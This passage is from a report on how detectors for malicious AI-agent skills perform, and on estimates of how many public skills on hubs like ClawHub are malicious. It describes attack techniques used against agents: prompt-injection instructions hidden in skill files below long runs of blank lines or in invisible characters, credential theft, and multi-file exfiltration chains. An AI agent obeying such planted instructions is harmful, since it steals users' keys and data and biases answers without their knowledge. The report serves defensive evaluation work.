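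Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk report that their detectors for the most serious problems each caught 90 to 100 percent of 76 confirmed malicious skills and raised no alarm on 100 popular skills. The detection rate is weaker evidence because the researchers found the 76 by reviewing skills that their detectors had already flagged, so an attack that all the detectors missed would have been left out of the test. The lack of false alarms is more useful, since it shows that a scanner can look for these problems without blocking the skills that people use most.

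## How detectors for malicious skills work and how well they do

Snyk's test of its own detectors measured recall, the share of malicious skills that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless skills that it flags by mistake. Such a test needs both, because a detector that flags every skill has perfect recall and one that flags none has no false positives. Someone who receives a warning cares most about precision, the share of flagged skills that are malicious. Precision depends on both rates and on how common malicious skills are.

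Detectors match patterns, use a language model to review the skill, or run the skill in a sandbox with fake credentials. Many products combine these methods.

### Pattern matching

A pattern matcher compares a skill's files with a list of rules, without running any code. One rule may match a known malicious address, and another may match a script that reads a password file and then opens a network connection. Each match produces a finding with a severity rating, and the detector combines the findings into a verdict.

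*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Four of them, using only rules, took between 0.05 and 25 seconds per skill. ClawHub's rule engine blocked no benign skills but caught only 7.4 percent of the malicious ones. The community tool skillscan-security caught 85.1 percent but also blocked half of the benign skills.

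Rules do worst at detecting attacks written in plain language. Using only its rules, Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 7.5 percent of the attacks written mostly as prose in one of the study's test collections, and it caught 96.8 percent with a language model added. Stricter rules would cause more false alarms, because benign skills match them too. For example, a rule in skillscan-security for undeclared network access matched 48.3 percent of the malicious skills and 29.3 percent of the benign ones.

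### Review by a language model

A language model takes the skill's text as input and outputs findings with explanations. Some detectors give the model everything in one prompt, while others let it open files one at a time, as an agent would. In the tests by Yang, Ying and colleagues, the best performer was skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through a review. With the open model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0 percent of the malicious skills and blocked 6.3 percent of the benign ones.

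These detectors found the harmful content in 64 to 90 percent of the attacks they missed, depending on the detector, but either rated it too low to block the skill or had the model dismiss it. In 92 cases, skill-vetter let a skill through because the folder contained no code that carried out the harmful instructions. This was also true of ClawHavoc's skills, whose malware was always outside the skill folder.

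Many false alarms involved credentials. One detector blocked clawcall, a skill for making phone calls, because the skill sent its key to the service that had issued it, which is how programs normally log in.

The choice of model matters too. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter caught slightly more malicious skills but blocked 30.8 percent of the benign ones. Better instructions cut the average number of false alarms with GPT-5.4 from 66 to 9 on a new set of 150 benign skills, and the detector also missed fewer attacks. But on a test collection that the researchers hadn't used to write the new instructions, the version with Qwen3.6 still missed about 114 of 154 malicious skills.

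A detector can also give different verdicts on the same skill from one run to the next. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, running on Qwen3.6, gave different verdicts across three runs for 64.3 percent of the skills in one real-world collection. Reviews cost from a small fraction of a cent to 55 cents per skill, so reviewing 100,000 skills with the most expensive setup would cost about $55,000.

### Sandbox runs with fake credentials

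A sandbox detector gives an agent the skill and a task on an isolated machine stocked with fake keys and files, then records what happens. If a fake key that the task didn't need is sent to an unknown server, that is much stronger evidence that the skill is malicious than a suspicious line in a file.

Liu and colleagues planted fake service keys and remote-login keys, then ran the skills and recorded network traffic, file changes and requests to the operating system. Human reviewers still had to sort the results, and they did not confirm 605 of the flagged skills as malicious. Most of these were legitimate tools that do sensitive work, such as credential managers and security-testing programs.

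*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reduced such false alarms with a controlled experiment. The system gives an agent the same task with and without the skill, both in an ordinary simulated environment and in one with an added decoy, such as a password file the task doesn't require. An action counts against the skill only if the skill caused it, the agent completed it and the advertised job didn't need it. On SkillTrustBench, a public test set, the system caught 96.1 percent of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of benign ones. Cisco's scanner, used with a language model, caught 97.0 percent but wrongly flagged 53.7 percent.

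A sandbox still misses attacks whose triggers don't occur during the run, and the agent may also refuse the task or run out of time. SkillSentry labels such tests "unresolved", and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) treats them as inconclusive rather than as evidence of safety.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a sandbox record adds to a language model's review. With only the skill's files, the model had an F1 score of 0.70. The score rose to 0.85 with the sandbox record and 0.89 with rule matches as well. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. The full system caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 60 benign ones.

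### MalSkills

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, built a detector for attacks that are spread over several files. Their example is a skill for troubleshooting remote access. Its SKILL.md has the agent prepare a bundle of diagnostic data, a configuration file adds the user's Amazon cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. MalSkills, released in March 2026, examines such a skill in three steps:

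1. It lists every sensitive operation, such as reading a file or contacting a server. A set of 2,665 rules finds these in code, and a language model adds operations that the rules miss, including those requested in prose. The model has to point to specific lines and doesn't give a verdict.
2. It works out what each operation acts on and draws a graph of how data moves between them. In the example, the graph connects the credentials to the bundle and the bundle to the upload.
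3. It compares the graph with known attack patterns, then has a language model judge whether the connected operations amount to an attack.

On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 popular benign skills from ClawHub, MalSkills caught 92 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of the benign ones. The researchers then tested it with parts removed. Without the rules in the first step, it caught only 27 malicious skills. Without the language model in the last step, it wrongly flagged 49 benign ones. Without the language model in the first step, it caught just one fewer malicious skill than the full system, probably because the malicious samples all came from attacks that were already public and fairly explicit.

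Wang, He and colleagues also ran MalSkills on 150,108 distinct skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious. Of the 400, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from ClawHub, Skills Directory and skills.sh, which already had security checks. The registries had not yet confirmed the findings when the paper appeared.

MalSkills had a precision of 65 percent overall, but this varied widely between registries. On ClawHub, reviewers confirmed 230 of 252 flagged skills (91 percent), compared with 25 of 97 (26 percent) on Skills Directory. MalSkills may have done better on ClawHub because its developers had tested it on skills from there. Many of the false alarms were legitimate skills that download and run an installer. Nobody reviewed the skills that MalSkills didn't flag, so its recall in the field is unknown.

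### SKILLLITE and small models

A company may not want to send its private code to an outside AI service for review. *SKILLLITE*, from September 2026, instead uses models small enough to run on a single graphics card. Such models struggle to find a few suspicious lines in a large folder, so fixed rules first collect those lines and the surrounding text. The model then checks whether they fit the skill's stated purpose.

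The table compares the small model Gemma 4 E4B on its own with the same model inside SKILLLITE. All figures are percentages. The last row uses the 157 malicious skills from Liu and colleagues and 299 benign ones.

| Test set | Caught, model alone | Caught, SKILLLITE | Wrongly flagged, model alone | Wrongly flagged, SKILLLITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 47.4 | 86.9 | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| SkillTrustBench | 64.0 | 96.1 | 16.3 | 5.0 |
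| Real-world skills | 3.8 | 73.7 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

SKILLLITE took 19 to 29 seconds per skill, while AI-Infra-Guard took 84 to 97 seconds with the same model. Without the step that compares the evidence with the skill's purpose, SKILLLITE's recall on SkillTrustBench fell from 96.1 to 29.2 percent, because the model shifted toward labeling skills benign.

The system missed 26 percent of the real-world malicious skills, mainly when a sensitive action seemed to fit the advertised purpose. Its F1 score was only 0.46 on real-world skills without code, compared with 0.93 on skills written in one programming language. This weakness is serious because most public skills contain no code.

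### MalSkillBench

*MalSkillBench*, released in June 2026, contains 3,944 malicious skills. Of these, 703 came from public sources and 27 from the test files of existing tools. A language model generated the other 3,214 by inserting attacks into legitimate skills. The attacks are based on real malicious software packages and known prompt injections. The generated skills cover 108 combinations of attack type, purpose and placement in the skill.

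A coding agent ran each generated skill in a sandbox with a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. The skill entered the collection only if the expected behavior appeared, and the generator could rewrite a failed skill up to three times. In the end, 94.5 percent of the code-level candidates and 75.8 percent of the instruction-level ones passed.

For code-level attacks, passing usually meant that the sandbox had recorded a file, network or program event that matched the attack. Instruction-level attacks leave fewer traces, so a language model judged the agent's reply. The model also passed skills whose instructions the agent had recognized and refused, so an instruction-level sample contains a recognizable attack that may not work.

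The researchers compared 12 detector configurations on these skills and on 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they treated as benign. They reported recall by attack type for four configurations. These results appear to cover only the generated skills.

| Detector | Code-level attacks caught (%) | Instruction-level attacks caught (%) | Benign skills wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
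| Sentry Skill Scanner, with language model | 99.8 | 97.6 | 23.4 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | 96.5 | 83.1 | 36.6 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2 | 74.8 | 15.5 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 46.9 | 18.7 | 9.6 |

Seven of the other eight configurations caught between 8.7 and 44.6 percent of all malicious skills, including VirusTotal at 21.6 percent and Snyk's Agent Scan at 28.7 percent. The eighth, SkillScan-Security, caught 84.0 percent but wrongly flagged 63.6 percent of the benign skills. Skills that used instructions to bias an agent's answers, as money-radar did with financial advice, were especially hard to detect. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8 percent of them, and Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 32.1 percent.

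The ranking was very different on the 703 collected skills alone, where VirusTotal's recall rose to 87.9 percent. Most of these skills delivered malware through a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81 percent of them. VirusTotal caught 99.3 percent of the malware-delivery skills but only 9.1 percent of those that stole credentials. Its antivirus engines had found nothing in a ClawHavoc package in February, so its high recall may come partly from signatures added after the campaign became public.

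Detectors that learn from examples have a similar problem with unfamiliar skills. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers on skills from some sources and tested them on skills from other sources. The strongest classifier still caught 95.6 percent of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4 percent of the benign ones.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

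Even a detector with better scores than these can produce mostly false alarms, because malicious skills are rare. Suppose a hub has 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious, and its detector catches 95 percent of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 152 | 1,997 | 2,149 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 97,843 | 97,851 |
| Total | 160 | 99,840 | 100,000 |

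Of the 2,149 warnings, 152 are correct, a precision of about 7 percent. For half the warnings to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.15 percent of the harmless skills.

The assumed share of malicious skills is close to what Liu and colleagues found, 157 of 98,380. Yang, Ying and colleagues later reviewed those 157 and judged only 95 clearly malicious. At that lower rate, precision in the example would be about 4 percent.

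Raising recall makes the problem worse. To catch 99 percent of malicious skills, the detector in *SkillScreen* (2026) had to flag 22.6 percent of benign ones. On the imaginary hub, that would produce more than 22,000 false alarms and a precision below 1 percent.

MalSkills raised far fewer false alarms than this arithmetic would predict. It wrongly flagged 5 percent of the benign skills in its test set, which would imply about 7,500 false alarms among the 150,108 skills it scanned, but it raised 220, or about 0.15 percent. A likely reason is that the test set used popular skills, which probably handle more files, accounts and installers than the average public skill.

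*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar effect in detectors that monitor agents rather than skills. When 2 percent of cases were attacks, one detector's precision was 11.7 percent if the other cases were ordinary and 3.9 percent if they were chosen to look suspicious. A hub therefore can't use a published false-positive rate to calculate how precise a detector will be on its own skills, and needs to test the detector on a random sample of them.

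### Automatic blocking and warnings to people

If the hub in the example blocked every flagged skill, it would stop 152 malicious ones and remove 1,997 harmless ones. Honest authors whose skills handle passwords or install software would probably suffer most. On the real ClawHub, blocking on the advice of NVIDIA's SkillSpector would remove 45.8 percent of the skills it has analyzed. Automatic blocking makes more sense when a skill does something honest skills almost never do, such as sending a fake key unrelated to its task out of a sandbox. Authors would still need a way to appeal.

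If the hub sent warnings to users instead, about 13 of every 14 warnings would be false. Users would probably learn to ignore them, as they do with constant approval prompts, and most couldn't check a warning themselves. The eight malicious skills without a warning might also look safer than they would on a hub with no detector.

The same warnings would be more useful to trained reviewers. One in 14 flagged skills is malicious, compared with one in 625 across the whole hub. At 15 minutes per skill, reviewers would need about 540 hours to check the flagged skills and 25,000 hours to check the whole hub.

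A second detector, such as a sandbox, could shorten the list further. If it confirmed 90 percent of the flagged malicious skills and wrongly confirmed 5 percent of the harmless ones, reviewers would have about 137 malicious and 100 harmless skills left to examine. This calculation assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent, but a harmless credential manager could easily trigger both.

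## How many public skills are malicious: the large scans

Published estimates of how many public skills are malicious range from 0.16 to 18.5 percent. The lowest comes from Liu and colleagues, who counted a skill only after they had run it and two people had judged it malicious. Most of the higher estimates count skills that a program flagged but nobody ran. The studies also cover different hubs, and several examined ClawHub while the ClawHavoc attackers were uploading hundreds of skills.

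### From 98,380 skills to 157

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, which linked to 11,246 GitHub repositories. They left out ClawHub, private skills and the AI companies' official skills.

The researchers first looked for 14 patterns associated with attacks, such as collecting keys, sending data to an outside server, or downloading code and running it. They used fixed rules to search the scripts and SKILL.md files, and GPT-5.2 to check the instructions for attempts to manipulate the agent. They found at least one pattern in 4,287 skills (4.4 percent). They classified the other 94,093 as likely benign and did not examine them further.

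They then ran each of the 4,287 in a sandbox with fake keys, which they named like real ones so that a script searching for keys would find them.

The researchers ran each skill three to five times with different inputs and set a limit of 60 seconds. The short limit made the study practical, because running 4,287 skills one after another takes about three days at a minute each but about six months at an hour each.

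Monitoring software recorded at least one warning sign in 762 skills. The signs were a fake key leaving the container, contact with an undocumented address, hidden code decoding itself, and unexpected use of administrator rights. Two of the authors independently read the code of all 762 skills and compared each skill's behavior with its documentation. Each gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 3, and a skill counted as malicious only if both judged it malicious with a confidence of at least 2. They disagreed about nine skills and resolved those using further evidence, such as recorded network traffic.

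| Stage | skills.rest | SkillsMP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 25,187 | 73,193 | 98,380 |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 814 | 3,473 | 4,287 |
| Confirmed as malicious | 21 | 136 | 157 |
| Confirmed share | 0.08% | 0.19% | 0.16% |

The two reviewers reached their verdicts independently of each other, but they had also written the 14 patterns, so these verdicts depended on the study's initial assumptions about what an attack looks like.

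### How far off 0.16 percent could be

One publisher used a template to make 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, or 54.1 percent. Without those 85, the overall rate would be 0.07 percent. They were apparently all on SkillsMP, and without them its rate would be about the same as that of skills.rest.

The rate would also be lower if the reviewers labeled too many skills malicious. Yang, Ying and colleagues later judged only 95 of the 157 skills clearly malicious, which would make the rate 0.10 percent.

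The study's own check for missed attacks suggests instead that the confirmed count could be too low, and by a much larger amount. In the sample of unconfirmed candidates, 93.2 percent had triggers that never fired. If that share held for all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and every one of those skills was malicious, the collection would contain about 4,000 malicious skills. That is 25 times the confirmed number and 4.1 percent of the collection.

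An unfired trigger is weak evidence of an attack, so 4.1 percent is a poor estimate. Liu and colleagues also sorted the whole sample into three groups: skills with unfired triggers, legitimate security tools, and attacks that needed several sessions. None of these fits an ordinary skill that matched a pattern by accident, even though one pattern matched phrases as common as "always run". Many such skills may have ended up in the first group.

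The paper's description of the skills that did set off a warning adds to the doubt. Liu and colleagues say that most of the 605 they examined and didn't confirm were harmless tools. Those harmless tools alone would make up more than 7 percent of the 4,130 candidates, but the reviewers classified only 4.9 percent of the sample as legitimate tools. Chance could explain the gap, but the reviewers may also have applied a looser definition of "dormant malware" to the sample than to the main count.

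Adding only the roughly 80 multi-session attacks estimated from the sample would raise the rate to 0.24 percent. This correction is more defensible, though it is based on about eight skills.

None of these figures covers attacks among the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. If one in 1,000 of those were malicious, that would add 94 malicious skills and bring the rate to about 0.25 percent. Liu and colleagues inspected 150 of them, but this sample can't be used to estimate how many attacks the patterns missed, because they chose it only to assemble a set of harmless examples and replaced 12 skills on which the reviewers disagreed.

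Liu and colleagues also report that their method was 99.6 percent precise in a test on 300 skills. The 150 malicious skills in that test came from the 157 the method had already confirmed, so the result mostly shows that the method is consistent with its own earlier findings.

The collection is also old. A later crawl in 2026 found about 1.2 million skills, 12.6 times as many, so the January rate may not hold for the newer skills.

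### Comparing declared and actual behavior

Unit 42 used a different test, Behavioral Integrity Verification, which checks whether a skill does what it claims to do. Suppose a note-taking skill declares that it reads and writes files, but its script also sends data over the internet. The method would report the undeclared network access without yet classifying it as careless or hostile.

To compare thousands of skills consistently, Unit 42 drew up a list of 29 capabilities. They fall into seven families, which include network access, file access, credentials and attempts to control the agent. The method then makes two lists for each skill:

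1. **Declared capabilities.** A program reads the structured fields in the skill's header, and a language model reads the descriptions. The model has to quote the passage that supports each capability it reports.
2. **Actual capabilities.** Another program examines the scripts and traces how data moves through them. A language model reads the instructions for prompt injection and attempts to override the user.

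An action that appears only on the second list is undeclared, which is the more dangerous kind of mismatch. The method also detects capabilities that the skill declares but never uses. Unit 42 considers these almost always harmless, since they tend to be left over from a template.

Unit 42 applied the method to all 49,943 skills that it found on OpenClaw's hub in early 2026. It found 250,706 mismatches, and 39,933 skills (80.0 percent) had at least one. A mismatch is weak evidence of an attack, because OpenClaw doesn't use the header to restrict what a skill does, and a skill works the same if its author leaves the header incomplete.

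A second step estimated why the mismatches occurred. Fixed rules classified about two-thirds of the cases, and a language model classified the rest by looking at all of a skill's mismatches together. Of the 163,754 mismatches in the published breakdown, the classifier attributed 81.1 percent to developer oversights, most often documentation errors, and 18.9 percent to hostile intent.

Undeclared use of credentials looked hostile in 56 percent of cases, and undeclared network access in 37 percent. Unit 42 therefore advises hubs against using one threshold for every kind of mismatch between declared and actual behavior. A threshold low enough to catch credential theft would also block many skills that only open a file without declaring it.

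In 5.0 percent of skills (2,490), several actions formed a possible attack chain. This is the closest figure to a rate of malicious skills. Two patterns made up 88 percent of the chains: reading a secret and then transmitting it, and taking control of the agent and then sending data out. Another 16.8 percent of skills had a mismatch that looked hostile but no chain.

Unit 42 didn't run the 2,490 skills, and it calls them candidates for review. Legitimate skills that log in to a service or run an installer can contain the same chains. Comparing them with the declared list should clear them, but only if their authors declared those actions, and most declarations were incomplete.

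In Liu and colleagues' study, 3.7 percent of flagged skills turned out to be malicious. At that rate, 92 of Unit 42's 2,490 candidates would be malicious, or 0.18 percent of the hub. The true share could be much higher, because Unit 42 looked for whole chains, while Liu and colleagues' first filter required only one suspicious pattern. Still, the calculation shows how far the 5.0 percent could fall if someone checked the candidates, which nobody has done.

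The method can also miss attacks. It has the usual limits of static inspection, and it could miss a malicious skill that openly declares network and file access and then uses both to steal documents, because the skill's declared and actual capabilities would match.

### ClawHub in the first days of February

Several other estimates date from the height of ClawHavoc. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk examined 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted at any time up to 3 February. Their detectors found at least one critical problem (prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download) in 534 of them, or 13.4 percent. Suspicious downloads were the most common, at 10.9 percent, which fits ClawHavoc's reliance on fake prerequisites.

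Beurer-Kellner and colleagues manually confirmed 76 skills as malicious, or 1.9 percent. They didn't have time to review everything the detectors had flagged, so the true number is at least 76 and probably well above it. They counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted copies under another name or account separately. Koi had counted 341 malicious skills on the same hub two days earlier.

*ClawdPwned*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, classified 49 of 2,556 OpenClaw skills (1.9 percent) as "likely malicious". It used a list of the ten main security risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The percentage matches Snyk's only by coincidence, because the two studies counted different things.

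Some of the 49 are clear attacks, such as a skill for Polymarket traders that extracted the private keys to their wallets. Whether others count as malicious depends on the definition. One skill collected full credit card details and made purchases without asking, which is reckless but close to what a shopping assistant is meant to do. Another helped users manipulate votes on Reddit from several accounts, which would mainly harm other Reddit users, not the person who installed it.

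Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* gives the best-known high estimate, reporting malicious behavior in around 17 percent of the OpenClaw skills that the antivirus company analyzed in the first week of February. Skills for cryptocurrency users were the most affected. The 17 percent figure is closer to Koi's 12 percent and Snyk's 13.4 percent for flagged skills than to the 1.9 percent that Snyk confirmed.

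### ESET's and VirusTotal's larger collections

Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports a much larger scan, in which the antivirus company ESET analyzed roughly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026. ESET flagged about 25,000 (2.8 percent) as suspicious and more than 3,000 (about one in 300) as directly malicious.

ESET had described its method when the total stood at just over 60,000. It inspects the skill's files, checks every web address they mention, follows a chain of downloads to the last program, and runs the skill in a sandbox. It repeats the process after each update. These checks could catch a ClawHavoc skill whose own folder looks harmless.

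Of the first 60,000 or so skills ESET counted, 28 percent were updates of existing ones. If ESET kept counting updates as separate skills, its total of 900,000 includes many skills more than once. Some of the malicious skills also seem to have been experiments. A group of "debugging helper" skills tried to open reverse shells to machines on the local network, where an attacker outside that network couldn't have received them.

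ESET also describes skills that are hard to classify. One charged the user for each use but only displayed the message "Feature under implementation". A researcher could reasonably call that fraud or an unfinished product. With 25,000 suspicious skills and 3,000 malicious ones, many such decisions would change the malicious rate.

The highest estimate, 18.5 percent, comes from the third part of VirusTotal's series *From Automation to Infection*, published in October 2026. VirusTotal analyzed 35,878 skills and classified 6,637 as malicious. Of those, 62 percent contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in ordinary language. A scan limited to scripts would have missed them and produced a rate of about 7 percent.

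VirusTotal found hidden instructions in only 90 of the malicious skills, or 1.4 percent. In 56 of these, the author had put the instructions below a long run of blank lines, sometimes more than 800, so that a person scrolling through the file would think it had ended. Another 28 used comments, and six used invisible characters.

VirusTotal's definition of malicious is broad enough to include skills that steal nothing. One looks up health statistics and has a hidden instruction to report malaria in Nigeria as zero. Another, a demonstration credited to Snyk's research team, only opens the computer's calculator. Both interfere with the agent without the user's knowledge.

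The 35,878 skills also all came from submissions to VirusTotal. People often submit a file because they already suspect it, and researchers submit whole collections of known malware. The 18.5 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the share of malicious skills on any hub.

### Scanners that disagree about the same skills

Holzbauer and colleagues removed most of these differences by comparing several scanners on the same hubs in March 2026. They collected the verdicts that ClawHub and skills.sh publish, then added verdicts from Cisco's Skill Scanner and their own reviewer based on GPT-5.3. The table gives the percentage of skills that each scanner flagged.

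| Scanner | ClawHub | skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.9 | Not used |
| GPT-5.3 reviewer | 38.8 | 27.3 |
| VirusTotal | 36.2 | Not used |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.7 | 14.0 |
| Agent Trust Hub | Not used | 13.8 |
| Snyk | Not used | 7.7 |
| Socket | Not used | 3.8 |

The scanners often flagged different skills, so they differed in more than how strict their thresholds were. On skills.sh, the GPT-5.3 reviewer flagged only a third of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, and Cisco's scanner flagged only a tenth of those the reviewer flagged.

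All five skills.sh scanners had examined a shared set of 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them (31 percent), but 6,032 of those had a warning from only one. All five flagged 33 (0.12 percent). The reported rate for the same skills on the same day could therefore be 31 or 0.12 percent, depending on how many scanners had to agree. This range is wider than the gap between Liu and colleagues' rate and VirusTotal's.

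Agreement among scanners doesn't prove that a skill is malicious either, since all five might flag a legitimate tool for testing passwords. Many skills are part of a larger GitHub project, and an action that looks odd in the skill may make sense in the project. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore sampled 2,887 skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 reviewer rated high-risk, and had a language model compare them with the surrounding documentation and code. Only 15 (0.52 percent) still looked suspicious.

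The 0.52 percent is a share of flagged skills, not of all skills. It also excludes ClawHub, the hub with the best-documented attacks. ClawHub stores skills without a surrounding project, so the correction doesn't apply to it.

The check may also be too generous. An attacker can supply a convincing project, as the person behind the fake Paperclip skills did by copying all of the real one. To save money, the researchers gave the model at most 200 lines from the SKILL.md and README files, and some of the blank stretches VirusTotal later found were much longer than that.

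Two researchers then reviewed 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign. This supports the view that most warnings were false, but the sample is small. If 15 percent of the flagged repositories had been malicious, a sample of 18 would still have contained none about one time in 20.

### Why the rates differ so much

The table puts the estimates in one place, from the strictest count to the loosest.

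| Source | Hub and date | What it counted | Method | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | Malicious behavior that two reviewers confirmed | Pattern search, sandbox run, manual review | 0.16% |
| ESET, via Expert Insights | Hubs not named, first half of 2026 | "Directly malicious" skills | File analysis, link checks, sandbox run | 0.33% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, up to 3 February 2026 | Skills confirmed by hand | Detectors, then partial manual review | 1.9% |
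| *ClawdPwned* | ClawHub, early 2026 | "Likely malicious" skills | Assessment against OWASP's list | 1.9% |
| Unit 42 | ClawHub, early 2026 | Possible multi-stage attacks | Static inspection | 5.0% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, up to 3 February 2026 | At least one critical problem | Detectors only | 13.4% |
| Bitdefender | ClawHub, first week of February 2026 | "Malicious behavior" | Company's own analysis | About 17% |
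| VirusTotal | Skills submitted to VirusTotal, October 2026 | Malicious code or instructions | Automated analysis | 18.5% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | skills.sh, March 2026 | A warning from one scanner | Five scanners, taken separately | 3.8–27.3% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub, March 2026 | A warning from one scanner | Four scanners, taken separately | 16.7–41.9% |
| Unit 42 | ClawHub, early 2026 | Any mismatch with the declaration | Static inspection | 80.0% |

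The reported rates depend most on how much evidence a study requires. Snyk's detectors flagged 13.4 percent of skills, and Snyk confirmed 1.9 percent by hand. The drop is proportionally larger in Liu and colleagues' collection, where Cisco's scanner rated 10.7 percent of skills critical and the researchers confirmed 0.16 percent. Many of the scanner's warnings had trivial causes. For example, it reported a standard Python function for preparing text searches as code injection and made-up passwords in test files as leaks.

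The date of a scan matters almost as much for ClawHub. On 1 February the hub had 2,857 skills, so a few busy accounts could account for a large share of them. The 314 skills that VirusTotal traced to hightower6eu a day later equal about 11 percent of that number. By mid-2026, when ClawHub had more than 67,000 skills, the 341 that Koi found would have made up 0.5 percent. Bitdefender's figure of 17 percent may well be accurate for one week in February, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the hub today.

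The choice of hub is harder to separate from the other causes. Cisco's scanner flagged only slightly more skills on ClawHub than on skills.sh, so the typical skill on ClawHub doesn't look much more dangerous. But ClawHavoc's uploads went to ClawHub, which Liu and colleagues didn't examine.

Two dates in the table also need caution. Unit 42 says it collected its 49,943 skills in early 2026, but Holzbauer and colleagues counted only 18,412 on ClawHub on 9 March. Unit 42 may have collected them later in the spring or counted something other than current listings. ESET's total covers six months of rapid growth, so it doesn't describe the hubs on any particular day.

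The studies that covered several hubs and did more than count warnings found much more similar rates. Liu and colleagues found that 0.16 percent of skills were malicious, ESET found 0.33 percent, and the MalSkills researchers confirmed 400 of 150,108, or 0.27 percent. All three probably missed some attacks, and ESET's figure may include repeated versions, but a few malicious skills per 1,000 fits the evidence better than one in six.

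### Who did the counting

Most of these numbers come from companies that sell protection against the problem they measured. Unit 42's report recommends Prisma AIRS, a product of its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Snyk sells security tools and used its report to promote its scanner, mcp-scan. ESET offers a free skills checker and includes the same checks in its paid products. Bitdefender sells antivirus software. VirusTotal advises readers to check skills with its own service before installing them. Liu et al. and Holzbauer et al. work at universities and have published their tools.

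Companies that sell scanners have an incentive to publicize high numbers. That incentive is a better reason to check what a number counts than to dismiss it. The two university teams are the most skeptical of scanner warnings, but ESET's rate is among the lowest, and Unit 42 stresses that sloppy documentation explains most of the mismatches it found. Companies also see attacks that universities don't, because they receive malware reports from their customers' computers.

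None of these rates measures a particular user's chance of installing a malicious skill, because people don't choose skills at random. Snyk's critical-level detectors flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh in February, so someone who installed only those would have faced a lower risk than the overall rate suggests. But the install counts for the copied Paperclip skills, even if inflated, suggest that a few skills can make up a much larger share of installs than of listings.

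## What happens after discovery: hub screening, removal and clean-up

Once someone finds a malicious skill, a hub can stop new downloads, but it can't undo what the skill has already done on people's computers. ClawHub has published the most about how it handles malicious skills. In January 2026 it had no security review, and by June it was checking every new version of a skill with three scanners and a language model.

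### How ClawHub screens and blocks skills

ClawHub's first measure relied on its users. They could report a skill, and more than three separate reports hid it automatically.

On 7 February, OpenClaw announced the VirusTotal checks. ClawHub packs each new skill into a ZIP file and computes a hash, a short code that identifies the exact contents. If VirusTotal has already analyzed the same package, ClawHub uses the stored result. Otherwise it uploads the package, and Code Insight, the language-model tool that caught the Yahoo Finance skill, reads the whole skill. ClawHub approves skills with a benign result, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily, which can catch malware that antivirus companies have only just identified. These scans can miss an attacker's change to an outside page that a skill links to, because the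 skill's own files stay the same.

The announcement called the scans "not a silver bullet" and warned that harmful instructions written in ordinary language would not match a virus signature. OpenClaw built its own system, ClawScan, to look for such risks. ClawScan began as an AI agent prompted to check skills for the dangers on OWASP's list for agents.

On 1 June, OpenClaw added SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA that compares a skill's stated purpose with its behavior. ClawScan now uses the results from SkillSpector, VirusTotal and OpenClaw's own pattern matcher, along with the skill's origin and moderation history, to rate each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings don't block a skill by themselves. Each skill also has a Skill Card, which summarizes who published it, what it can do and what ClawScan found.

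Users see a different set of labels on the skill's page. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* defines them as follows:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pass | No visible issue above low risk |
| Review | Read the findings before installing; the skill may be legitimate |
| Warn | A high-impact concern or warning sign |
| Malicious | Do not install |
| Pending | The checks have not finished |
| Error | ClawHub could not complete the checks |

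A separate risk level describes how much power the skill has when used as intended. A skill that publishes posts may get "Review" and a medium risk level because it can act through the user's account, even if nothing suggests its author is dishonest.

In February, VirusTotal scanned skills after publication, so people may have been able to download an unchecked skill for a short period. OpenClaw described the June process as a check that every skill must pass before publication. If it works as described, users should no longer be able to download a new skill before its check is finished.

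ClawHub can also act against publishers. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can respond to severe findings with a hold that hides a publisher's skills until it has reviewed the problem. It also checks daily for signs of abuse by publishers. It can warn a publisher automatically and then penalize the account if the signs persist after a deadline. Bans are useful against attackers like hightower6eu, who uploaded hundreds of skills from one account, but a banned attacker can return with another GitHub account once it meets ClawHub's minimum age.

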